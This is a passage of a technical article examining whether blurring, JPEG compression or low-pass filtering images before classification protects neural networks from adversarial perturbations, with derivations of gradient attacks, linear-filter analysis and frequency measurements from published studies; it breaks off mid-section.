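# Can filtering images before classification defend against adversarial perturbations?

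## Adversarial perturbations and the proposal to filter them out

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. People usually don't notice the change. Researchers first described the effect in neural networks in 2013. Because the perturbations tend to look like faint noise, several groups soon suggested removing them by slightly blurring or compressing every image before classifying it.

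A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Files store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually work with these values divided by 255. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. For ImageNet, a much harder set with 1,000 classes, networks commonly take 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that turns this list, $x$, into one probability per class and predicts the class with the highest probability. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the millions of numbers adjusted during training. Training uses a loss, $L(f_\theta(x), y)$, which grows as the probability of the correct label $y$ shrinks. The gradient of the loss gives its slope with respect to every weight, and training uses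 it to change the weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

An attacker can hold a network's weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) gives a typical example. A network assigned a photograph of an agama lizard a probability of 0.99 for "agama". After a change of 1/255 per colour value, it assigned 0.93 to "rock crab" and 0.00006 to "agama".

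### Two attacks and their budgets

With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace the lizard with a crab. Every attack therefore has a perturbation budget. The most common kind, written ℓ∞, caps the change to each value in the image. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. The attacker can shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by this much at once.

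The ℓ2 budget caps the root-sum-square of the changes, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$. The attacker can spread the change across many values or concentrate it in a few. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3/255 to every value, or a change of half the range to a single value.

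The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the image and $\varepsilon$ is the ℓ∞ budget. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so nearly every value moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, show where the formula comes from. Close to $x$, the loss is roughly a linear function of the perturbation $\delta$:

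$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \langle \nabla_x L,\ \delta \rangle$$

When no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the inner product is largest if every entry has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its slope. The loss then rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. If each of the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture had a slope of just 0.001, a step of 4/255 would raise the loss by about 2.4, enough to cut the probability of the right class roughly tenfold. Random noise of the same size can look similar, but it would typically change the loss by only about 0.006 because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

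The linear approximation gets worse as the image moves, so a stronger attack takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $S$ is the set of images within the budget of the original. The projection $\Pi_S$ moves any image outside $S$ to the nearest point in $S$. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping the change to each value, so if the budget is 8/255, a change of 9/255 is cut to 8/255. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The attack usually starts from a random point in $S$. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe this as a significant improvement on starting from the image itself. They also note that FGSM has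 a low success rate, especially when the defender anticipates it, so resisting FGSM alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

### Spatial frequency and what each filter removes

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness or colour varies across an image. A clear sky that darkens slowly towards the top is low frequency; the weave of a cloth is high frequency. The discrete Fourier transform makes this exact by rewriting the image as a sum of waves. For one colour channel of $N_1 \times N_2$ pixels,

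$$X_{k_1,k_2} = \sum_{n_1=0}^{N_1-1}\sum_{n_2=0}^{N_2-1} x_{n_1,n_2}\; e^{-2\pi i\,(k_1 n_1/N_1 \,+\, k_2 n_2/N_2)}$$

The coefficient $X_{k_1,k_2}$ measures how much the image contains of the wave with $k_1$ cycles down and $k_2$ cycles across. The coefficient $X_{0,0}$ is the sum of all the pixels, so it measures overall brightness. The highest-frequency wave the grid can hold alternates between light and dark at every pixel. The squared magnitude of a coefficient is the energy at that frequency. The inverse transform recovers the image exactly. The cosine transform also splits the image into waves, but it uses only cosines, so its coefficients are real numbers.

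A low-pass filter multiplies each coefficient by a fixed factor, near 1 for the low frequencies in its pass band and near 0 above them, then transforms the result back into an image. Shaham and colleagues kept the coefficients inside a circle of radius 65 around zero frequency. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which is equivalent to shrinking the coefficients more as the frequency rises. Both operations are linear, so filtering an image plus a perturbation gives the filtered image plus the filtered perturbation.

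Median filtering replaces each pixel with the median, or middle value, of its neighbourhood. It removes isolated specks but keeps sharp edges, even though sharp edges contain many high frequencies. It is not linear, because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. For example, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) both have median 0, but their sum, (0, 1, 1), has median 1.

JPEG compression is also nonlinear. It converts the colours to one brightness channel and two colour channels, shrinks the colour channels, cuts each channel into 8 × 8 blocks and takes the cosine transform of each block. Then it divides every coefficient by a constant and rounds to the nearest whole number, which sets many of the high-frequency coefficients to zero. This rounding can remove a small change or enlarge it. With a constant of 20, a coefficient of 9 is decoded as 0 and one of 11 as 20, so a perturbation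 that moves the coefficient from 1 to 9 disappears, while one that moves it from 9 to 11 becomes ten times larger. Describing an operation by the frequencies it removes is therefore exact for blurring but only approximate for the other two operations.

### The case for filtering

Perturbations from many attacks look like high-frequency noise to a human observer, and Kurakin and colleagues give this as the reason many authors proposed JPEG compression, median filters and other denoising. People are not very sensitive to the finest detail in a picture, which is why JPEG can discard much of it, and they recognise objects well without it. A classifier should therefore be able to do without it too.

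Photographs also hold most of their energy at low frequencies. As a rule of thumb, the energy per coefficient falls with the square of the frequency. If a filter keeps only the frequencies up to half the maximum in each direction of a 224 × 224 photograph, pixel noise loses three quarters of its energy, because that energy is spread evenly over all the coefficients. Under the square rule, the photograph loses only about one seventh of its variation around average brightness, so on these figures the filter is worthwhile.

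Dziugaite and colleagues add an argument that does not involve frequency. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, and training barely constrains how a network behaves elsewhere. They suggest that adversarial perturbations exploit this by pushing an image out of the region that the training data cover. Nearly all the images in the standard data sets have been JPEG-compressed at some point, so compressing an altered image again might move it back towards that region.

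Filtering is also convenient because a filter works on any classifier, takes a fraction of the computing that the network itself needs, and requires no retraining. But on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, Shaham and colleagues found that their low-pass filter cut an unmodified network's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.6% to 85.5%, and JPEG compression cut it to 88.3%. Training the network on filtered images might recover some of that loss, but that would give up the advantage of not retraining.

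The weakness of the calculation above is that it treats the perturbation as noise that spreads its energy evenly and is not adapted to the filter. Early evidence cast doubt on this assumption. In the 2016 experiments, JPEG undid much of the damage at 1/255 but little at 5/255 and 10/255. Kurakin and colleagues also observe in a footnote that blurring perturbations often reveals substantial low-frequency content. Perturbations may look high-frequency simply because the eye picks out that part.

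### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in whether they have the classifier's weights, know about the preprocessing, and can see any random choices the defence makes. An unaware attacker might download a public network without knowing that a website compresses every upload before using it. Many papers, including Shaham and colleagues', call this setting grey-box. An attacker who knows about the filter $g$ can treat the filter and the network as one function, $f_\theta(g(x))$, and look for perturbations that fool the pair. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

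Papers define "white-box" differently. Kurakin and colleagues use it to mean full knowledge of the model, while Shaham and colleagues also require full knowledge of the preprocessing. A white-box result for a filter is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the attacker knew about the filter.

An attacker without the weights can train a similar network, create adversarial examples against it, and try them on the target. The share of examples that also fool the target in such a transfer attack ranges from a few percent to almost all, depending on the models and the data. If the target answers queries, the attacker can also submit altered images and keep the changes that help, which requires no gradient.

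A defence might also make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. Even an attacker who knows the whole procedure won't know the amount drawn for a given image, so the attacker's natural response is to look for a perturbation that works on average over many draws.

Preprocessing can also cause gradient masking, which hides the gradient without removing the errors. JPEG compression has this effect, though it wasn't designed to. Its rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient there is zero and PGD run naively through it has no direction to follow. An attack can still search for perturbations that fool the network if it needs no gradient or replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation.

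For these reasons, a figure such as "80% robust accuracy", the share of images still classified correctly under attack, is meaningful only alongside the attack, the budget and the attacker's knowledge. Kurakin and colleagues warn that even a whole suite of attacks prepared in advance is not an adequate test, since a defence may fail against a method its designer did not foresee. This is a practical worry for filters, because only a handful are common and an attacker can guess which one is in use.

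### Adversarial training, the standard comparison

The main alternative to cleaning the image is to change the network. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on the training images while the network learns, and trains it to classify the attacked versions correctly:

$$\min_\theta \ \sum_{i} \ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximization finds the attacker's best perturbation, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with the usual ten attack steps, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation.

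RobustBench is the public scoreboard for such models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*RobustBench*, 2021) built it around AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. They also invite adaptive attacks from outside, so that new defences are not designed only to beat AutoAttack. The scoreboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimisation loops at test time. Huang, Chen and Lin (*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, 2026) explain that adaptive attacks often break these defences, and that testing them properly takes more care and computing. The competitive models on RobustBench all use adversarial training.

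*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The most robust ones on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took adversarially trained models and damped small variations in their internal features. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher ImageNet robustness figure, 71.0%, for a model outside those 186, a network with a billion parameters trained on more than a billion images.

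| Data set and ℓ∞ budget | Work | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

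A preprocessing defence that claims to stop informed attackers has to be judged against these numbers at the same perturbation budgets. It could fall somewhat short and still be useful, because it needs few resources and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy too. Bunzel reported an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

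The right ceiling for the comparison is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% regardless of the amount of compute used. Of the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model misclassified, they judged 727 invalid because the image no longer clearly matched its label. They estimated that human accuracy on the full attacked set was also about 90%. That figure is uncertain because the only human judges were three members of the research team, but perturbations of up to 8/255 are evidently large enough to change what some of these tiny images show.

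Robustness within a perturbation budget also doesn't mean that a network classifies images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated to make a given model disagree with another, that model matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

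## What the mathematics says about a filter placed before a network

A filter followed by a classifier is itself a classifier. It has its own gradient and its own decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted class changes. When an attacker knows the filter, filtering helps only if it moves that boundary farther from ordinary images. For linear filters, we can work out when this happens.

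### The gradient through a filter

An image can be written as a list of pixel values, $x$, and any linear filter as a matrix $H$, so the filtered image is $Hx$. For a one-dimensional blur that adds half of each pixel's value to a quarter of each neighbour's, a typical row of $H$ contains ¼, ½ and ¼, with zeros elsewhere. Let $f$ be a single number the network computes from an image, such as the loss or the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The defended classifier computes $g(x) = f(Hx)$.

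If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the network receives $Hx + H\delta$. For small $\delta$,

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) \approx \langle \nabla f(Hx),\ H\delta \rangle = \langle H^{T}\nabla f(Hx),\ \delta \rangle$$

Moving $H$ to the other side of the inner product turns it into its transpose, $H^T$, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. The gradient of the defended classifier is therefore

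$$\nabla g(x) = H^{T}\,\nabla f(Hx)$$

A symmetric blur is its own transpose, so the attacker's gradient is the network's gradient at the blurred image, blurred once more. The software that trains networks computes this gradient automatically, and PGD can use it as usual. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes that cropping and rescaling an image are also differentiable, so the attacker can attack the whole pipeline.

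Shaham and colleagues derived a closely related formula for filters that keep some waves and discard the rest. Their "filtered gradient attack" filters the gradient but evaluates it at the unfiltered image. Another attack they tried evaluates the gradient at the filtered image but leaves out $H^T$. With a linear filter, the attacker can get the exact gradient by evaluating it at the filtered image and multiplying by $H^T$, so neither of these attacks tests a low-pass filter against the exact gradient.

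Robustness depends on the ratio of the score the attacker has to overcome to the size of the gradient, so a smaller gradient doesn't by itself make a classifier safer. For example, if $H$ merely halves the contrast of every image, the gradient of a linear classifier halves, but so does the score, and the distance to the boundary stays the same.

### A classifier with two directions

A simple example is a classifier that uses only two features of an image, the strength of one low-frequency pattern and the strength of one high-frequency pattern. It multiplies them by weights of 1 and 3 and adds the results, and the image is classified correctly if the score is positive. An image with strengths 2 and 0.2 scores 2 + 0.6 = 2.6.

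Moving the image in the direction opposite the weights lowers the score by $\sqrt{1^2+3^2} \approx 3.16$ per unit of distance. The smallest ℓ2 change that brings the score to zero is therefore 2.6/3.16 ≈ 0.82. This change lowers the low-frequency strength by 0.26 and the high-frequency strength by 0.78.

If a filter deletes the high-frequency pattern before classification, the score becomes 2.0. Only the weight of 1 is left to exploit, so the smallest change that fools the classifier also becomes 2.0. The old attack lowers the score only to 1.74 and fails. In this example, the filter more than doubles the size of the change an attacker needs, even if the attacker knows about the filter.

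The filter helps only to the extent that the network's weakness lies outside the pass band. If we add a second low-frequency pattern, with a weight of 3 and a strength of only 0.1, the filter keeps both low-frequency patterns. The defended score is then 2 + 0.3 = 2.3, and the smallest change that fools the network falls from 2.0 to 2.3/3.16 = 0.73. Without the filter, the three patterns together give a distance of 0.67, so filtering now increases the distance by only about 9%.

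The smallest perturbation that fools the unfiltered three-pattern classifier fails after filtering, leaving a score of 0.77. Testing only attacks designed without knowledge of the filter would therefore make the filter look effective, even though an attacker who knows about it needs only a slightly larger perturbation than before.

A filter can also bring the boundary closer. Swap the roles in the two-pattern example, so that the low-frequency pattern has a weight of 3 and a strength of 0.2 and the high-frequency pattern a weight of 1 and a strength of 2. The unfiltered distance is again 0.82, but deleting the high frequencies leaves a score of 0.6 and a distance of only 0.2. In general, let the low frequencies contribute $a$ to the score and $p$ to the length of the weight vector, and let the high frequencies contribute $b$ and $q$. With $a$ positive, removing the high frequencies helps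 when

$$1 + \frac{b}{a} \;<\; \sqrt{1 + \frac{q^2}{p^2}}$$

The left side measures the evidence that the filter throws away and the right side the sensitivity that it removes.

Many deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over small distances. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) describes the common ReLU unit, which passes positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, as a switch. As long as no switch flips, the network is a linear function of the image with some effective weight vector $w_{\mathrm{eq}}(x)$. A small perturbation flips few switches, so the arithmetic above holds approximately.

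### What a blur weakens

Real blurs don't delete frequencies cleanly. Their effect on each one is the gain, the factor by which the filter multiplies a wave of that frequency. Take the kernel [1, 2, 1]/4, which is the blur described above, and apply it to the wave $\cos(\omega n)$, where $n$ counts pixels and $\omega$ is the angle by which the wave advances from one pixel to the next:

$$\tfrac14\cos(\omega(n-1)) + \tfrac12\cos(\omega n) + \tfrac14\cos(\omega(n+1)) = \frac{1+\cos\omega}{2}\,\cos(\omega n)$$

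The wave keeps its shape and shrinks by $(1+\cos\omega)/2$. At $\omega = \pi$, where the wave alternates at every pixel, the gain is zero.

| Wave | Gain of [1, 2, 1]/4 | Same blur four times | Gain of [1, 1, 1]/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega = \pi$ (repeats every 2 pixels) | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| $\omega = \pi/2$ (every 4 pixels) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| $\omega = \pi/4$ (every 8 pixels) | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

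The last column is a plain average of three pixels. The textbook chapter *Blur Filters* points out that this is a poor low-pass filter because its gain doesn't fall steadily with frequency. It cancels a wave that repeats every three pixels but lets through a third of the finest wave, with light and dark swapped. The [1, 2, 1] kernel avoids this problem but still passes half of a four-pixel wave and most of an eight-pixel one. Blurring four times nearly removes the four-pixel wave, but it also removes about half the eight-pixel detail in the photograph itself.

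If the filter's gain for a wave is above zero, an attacker can offset the weakening by starting with a larger wave. To deliver a four-pixel wave of size 2/255 to the network, the attacker adds one of size 4/255. For an eight-pixel wave, 2.3/255 is enough.

Retraining the network behind the blur can undo the protection. In the two-pattern example, if the filter halves the high-frequency pattern instead of deleting it, the smallest change that fools the classifier rises from 0.82 to 1.28 with the old weights. But a retrained classifier can double its high-frequency weight to 6. The filter and classifier together then compute exactly what the original classifier did, so the smallest change falls back to 0.82. A real network may not reverse a blur this exactly, but the filter makes reversal impossible only where its gain is zero, meaning it removes the pattern completely.

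### How many directions remain

Even a filter that deletes some frequencies completely leaves an attacker many numbers to adjust. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, confined perturbations of 299 × 299 pixel images to the lowest 128 × 128 components of the cosine transform, about 18% of the total. Over three colour channels, that leaves 49,152 adjustable numbers, sixteen times as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 image, and ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are easy to fool. The confined perturbations still fooled ImageNet classifiers.

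A count of dimensions doesn't say how much the attacker loses, because that depends on how the network's sensitivity is spread over them. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues analysed a linear classifier $w^T x$ whose $N$ weights are random. Their defence keeps the $K$ largest coefficients of each image in some basis. As long as the perturbation doesn't change which coefficients are largest, it acts as a projection $P$. With an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacks can change the score by these amounts:

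- No defence: $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights.
- Unaware attacker, who uses $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$: about $K/N$ of the undefended amount.
- Informed attacker, who uses $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(Pw)$: $\varepsilon\|Pw\|_1$.

If each basis pattern is concentrated on a few pixels, the informed attacker's effect also provably shrinks by roughly $K/N$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof does not cover low-pass filters, because the waves they keep extend across the whole image.

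If the low-pass filter is fixed and the weights are random, the filter keeps a fraction $K/N$ of the energy in $w$ and spreads it over all the pixels. A typical entry of $Pw$ is $\sqrt{K/N}$ times as large as a typical entry of $w$, and the sum of absolute values shrinks by the same factor. With 18% of the components kept, the unaware attacker retains 18% of the original effect and the informed attacker 43%. An informed attacker who needed a perturbation of 1/255 without the filter would need about 2.3/255 with it, well under the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The filter would help less if the network is mostly sensitive to low frequencies, and more if it relies on fine detail.

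Retraining the network on filtered images can remove even this modest gain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that keeps only an image's first principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and assumed the attacker knew the defence. For a network without convolutions, the average perturbation needed to fool it was nearly three times as large with 25 components as with all 784, but almost any unprotected convolutional network was more robust. They also rebuilt the digits from a few components and trained a convolutional network on the resulting images. It was no more robust than one trained on the originals.

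### A blur and a convolution make one convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds the results. A blur does the same with fixed weights, so a blur followed by a convolutional layer is two convolutions in a row, and these are equivalent to a single one. Take the blur [1, 2, 1]/4 and the kernel [1, −1], which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels:

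$$\tfrac14[1,2,1] * [1,-1] = \tfrac14\big([1,2,1,0] - [0,1,2,1]\big) = \tfrac14[1,1,-1,-1]$$

An unfiltered network whose first layer uses the four weights on the right gives the same outputs as the filtered network. The merged kernel's width is the sum of the two kernels' widths minus one, so a 3 × 3 blur before a 7 × 7 layer becomes a single 9 × 9 layer. Merging also works when a layer moves more than one pixel at a time, and *DepthShrinker* (Fu et al., 2022) gives the general formula for this case.

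Attacking a blurred network with knowledge of the blur is therefore the same as attacking an ordinary network with a slightly different first layer. Xin Li and Fuxin Li reported in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) that a 3 × 3 average recovered most of their adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner observed that this average is one more convolutional layer, and tested it. The blur undid 80% of the perturbations made without taking it into account. When they ran the same attack through the blur, the average size of the perturbation needed did not increase. By the reasoning of the two-direction example, the network must have been vulnerable to perturbations of about the same size inside the blur's pass band.

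The merger is not always exact, for example at the edges of the image, where networks usually add a border of zeros (padding) so that the kernel has something to cover. *From Deep to Shallow* (Shulzhenko, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) notes that an exact merger requires the second layer to have no padding. Suppose a blur has weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and acts on a row of pixels that all equal 1, with zeros beyond the end. The last pixel becomes 0.75. If the second layer computes differences between neighbouring pixels, subtracting the padded zero gives 0.75. In the merged version, the blur also produces a value of 0.25 just past the edge, so the difference is 0.5. For a 3 × 3 blur and a padded 7 × 7 layer on a 224 × 224 image, this affects about 5% of the layer's outputs, all along the border.

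Kernel size sets another limit. A 7 × 7 first layer can exactly reproduce a 3 × 3 blur followed by a 5 × 5 kernel, but generally not the same blur followed by a 7 × 7 kernel, though it may come close. Shulzhenko and colleagues merged pairs of layers in a CIFAR-10 network, which was 91.61% accurate with exact 5 × 5 kernels and 91.28% accurate with learned 3 × 3 replacements. Those were ordinary layers rather than blurs, so the result only suggests that a smaller kernel can reproduce most of a filter's effect.

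A small kernel cannot reproduce a filter that deletes a whole band of frequencies. The gain of a row of seven weights is a polynomial with at most six zeros, so the row can cancel at most six frequencies exactly and can only weaken the others. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels must spread over many frequencies. A sharp low-pass filter can therefore remove a band of frequencies that the first layer cannot. The filter is still a matrix $H$, so the gradient formula applies unchanged.

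Nonlinear filters do not merge with a convolution. Where they are smooth, the attacker can still use the chain rule, with the filter's local derivatives in place of $H$. JPEG's rounding is not smooth, so the attacker needs the workarounds mentioned earlier.

In principle, a nonlinear filter could also leave natural images unchanged while shrinking every departure from them. A linear low-pass filter cannot do this because it treats the low-frequency part of a perturbation exactly as it treats the photograph. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, analysed an idealised version of such a nonlinear filter. They found that it works well when the misclassified region lies near the limit of the attacker's budget and fails when that region is close to the image itself. The bilateral filter, which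 averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, is closer to this ideal in design, but on its own it achieved little. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of about 8/255, CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested with it had a robust accuracy of 1.0%, compared with 0.2% without it.

### Why a network might not learn the filter

The algebra shows that a first layer can represent a blur, but not that training will produce one, even if the blur would make the network safer. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on unaltered images, so it does not directly reward resistance to adversarial perturbations.

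Such training could produce the weights of 1 and 3 in the two-direction example. Suppose the low-frequency pattern has an average strength of 2 in one class and −2 in the other, the high-frequency pattern averages 0.2 and −0.2, and the strengths vary independently around these averages in a bell curve. The most accurate linear classifier weights each pattern by its average divided by its variance. If the high-frequency pattern's variance is one thirtieth of the low-frequency pattern's, it gets three times the weight. An attacker can exploit the large weight given to such a faint but consistent cue. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so faint cues there may well be consistent.

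Small kernels seem to encourage networks to use high-frequency cues. Ortega Caro and colleagues hid a faint class-dependent signal in the low, middle or high frequencies of every CIFAR-10 image and trained several kinds of linear network on the result. All of them learned to use the low-frequency signal almost perfectly. With the signal in the high frequencies, a network with three layers of small kernels reached 98% accuracy. Networks with kernels as wide as the image stayed at about 41%, as did fully connected networks, which give every pixel its own weight in every unit. Linear networks achieved roughly the same accuracy with no hidden signal. In other experiments, larger kernels made the perturbations less high-frequency but did not make the networks much harder to fool overall.

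Adversarial training gives a classifier a reason to learn its own low-pass filter, because it penalises sensitivity directly. For the image (2, 0.2), the boundary is farthest away when the weights are proportional to the image itself, for example 1 and 0.1. The smallest fooling change is then 2.01, slightly more than the 2.0 achieved by deleting the high-frequency pattern. In effect, the classifier has learned a low-pass filter that keeps a little high-frequency evidence, because the benefit outweighs the added sensitivity. Only inspecting the first layers of real networks can show whether they end up like this.

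## Measurements of the frequencies that attacks and classifiers use

A low-pass filter helps against an informed attacker only if the sensitivity it removes outweighs the evidence it discards. Researchers have measured both in real networks. Some add or remove chosen frequencies and count the classifier's errors, while others take the Fourier transform of the perturbations that attacks find.

### Adding one wave at a time

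Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested each frequency separately. They took a wave $U_{i,j}$, an image whose Fourier transform is zero except at the frequency $(i,j)$ and its mirror image, and scaled it to an ℓ2 size of 1. Then they added it to a test image $X$:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $v$ sets the size of the wave and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. They perturbed each colour channel independently, recorded the error rate over many images, and plotted the rates for all frequencies as a grid, called a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

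On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues set $v$, the size of each added wave, to 4, which over 32 × 32 pixels is a typical change of about 32/255 per value. That is four times the usual ℓ∞ budget, but they did not optimise the waves against the network. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and adding random noise to the training images both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest ones. When the researchers added noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained in those two ways.

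A normally trained ImageNet network showed the same sensitivity to all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves cut its accuracy to below 30% with $v$ at 15.7 and below 10% with $v$ at 24, although people could still tell what the pictures showed. Yin and colleagues concluded that an attacker could easily find errors by searching the low frequencies, and that nobody should expect JPEG or any other way of removing high frequencies to stop a worst-case attack. Later tests of attacks restricted to low frequencies provide direct evidence on this prediction.

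A single wave can also serve as an attack. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) proves that the perturbation a stack of convolutions amplifies most is a single wave, because each convolution multiplies a wave by a gain without changing its frequency. The proof covers networks without nonlinear units, on images that wrap around at the edges. If a layer's filter moves more than one pixel at a time, the most amplified perturbation can be a mixture of a few waves.

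To test whether real networks behave similarly, they added the same wave to every image and counted how often the predicted class changed. The attacker chooses only the number of cycles down and across, and needs to see only the predicted labels. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10/255, the best wave changed 51% to 82% of the predictions of four convolutional networks, while random noise of the same size changed 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, one wave chosen for all four networks together changed 35% to 50% of predictions, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise. Fully connected networks mostly had no sensitive frequencies, which suggests that convolution is part of the cause.

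The most effective waves on ImageNet had middle frequencies, and the networks were relatively robust to the highest ones. This is consistent with the heat map that Yin and colleagues made with $v$ at 15.7, because that map covers only frequencies up to 31 cycles per image, out of a possible 112. Tsuzuku and Sato also found that FGSM perturbations had most of their energy at the frequencies where single waves worked best, which varied with the data set and the network.

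### Why a flat spectrum counts as high frequency

Yin and colleagues ran PGD, a stronger attack, on every CIFAR-10 test image, kept the perturbations that succeeded, and averaged the size of their Fourier coefficients. The perturbations that fooled the normally trained network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network were strongest at low frequencies and had a spectrum much like that of a photograph.

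Under the square rule, by which energy falls with the square of frequency, a photograph has 64 times as much energy per coefficient at 2 cycles per image as at 16. A flat perturbation has the same energy at both, so its energy relative to the photograph's is 64 times greater at 16 cycles than at 2. Yin and colleagues call such perturbations high-frequency in this relative sense.

The same perturbation can also have a flat spectrum in one paper and a mostly high-frequency one in another, depending on how each paper plots it. Some plots show the average energy per coefficient, while others add up the energy of all coefficients at the same distance from zero frequency. There are more coefficients at larger distances, so a perturbation that looks flat in the first kind of plot appears as a rising curve in the second. In a 224 × 224 image, 59% of all coefficients lie between 56 and 112 cycles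 per image, and fewer than 0.1% lie below 3.5 cycles.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses wavelet packets, which repeatedly split an image into a lower and a higher frequency band, to compare each band of an attacked image with the same band of the original. After one split, the higher band had changed more. After three splits, the two bands that had changed most were the upper parts of lower-frequency bands, and the highest band came third. The paper's similarity score also depends on how much of the photograph a band contains, so a small perturbation to a nearly empty band can score as a large change.

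### What classifiers can learn from fine detail

A filter can also discard useful evidence. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images from which they had removed the low frequencies. People can barely see anything in these images without stretching the contrast, yet the networks reached about 50% accuracy on 1,000 classes. Networks trained on images with only the low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, got above 30%. High frequencies evidently carry a lot of information about the class, so using them helps a network do well in ordinary training.

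They also trained networks that always applied a moderate low-pass filter to their input. The filter kept the central 15 × 15 frequencies on CIFAR-10, about 22% of the total, and the central 45 × 45 on ImageNet, about 4%. They then measured accuracy on unaltered images and on standard sets of corrupted images, averaging the latter over five levels of severity.

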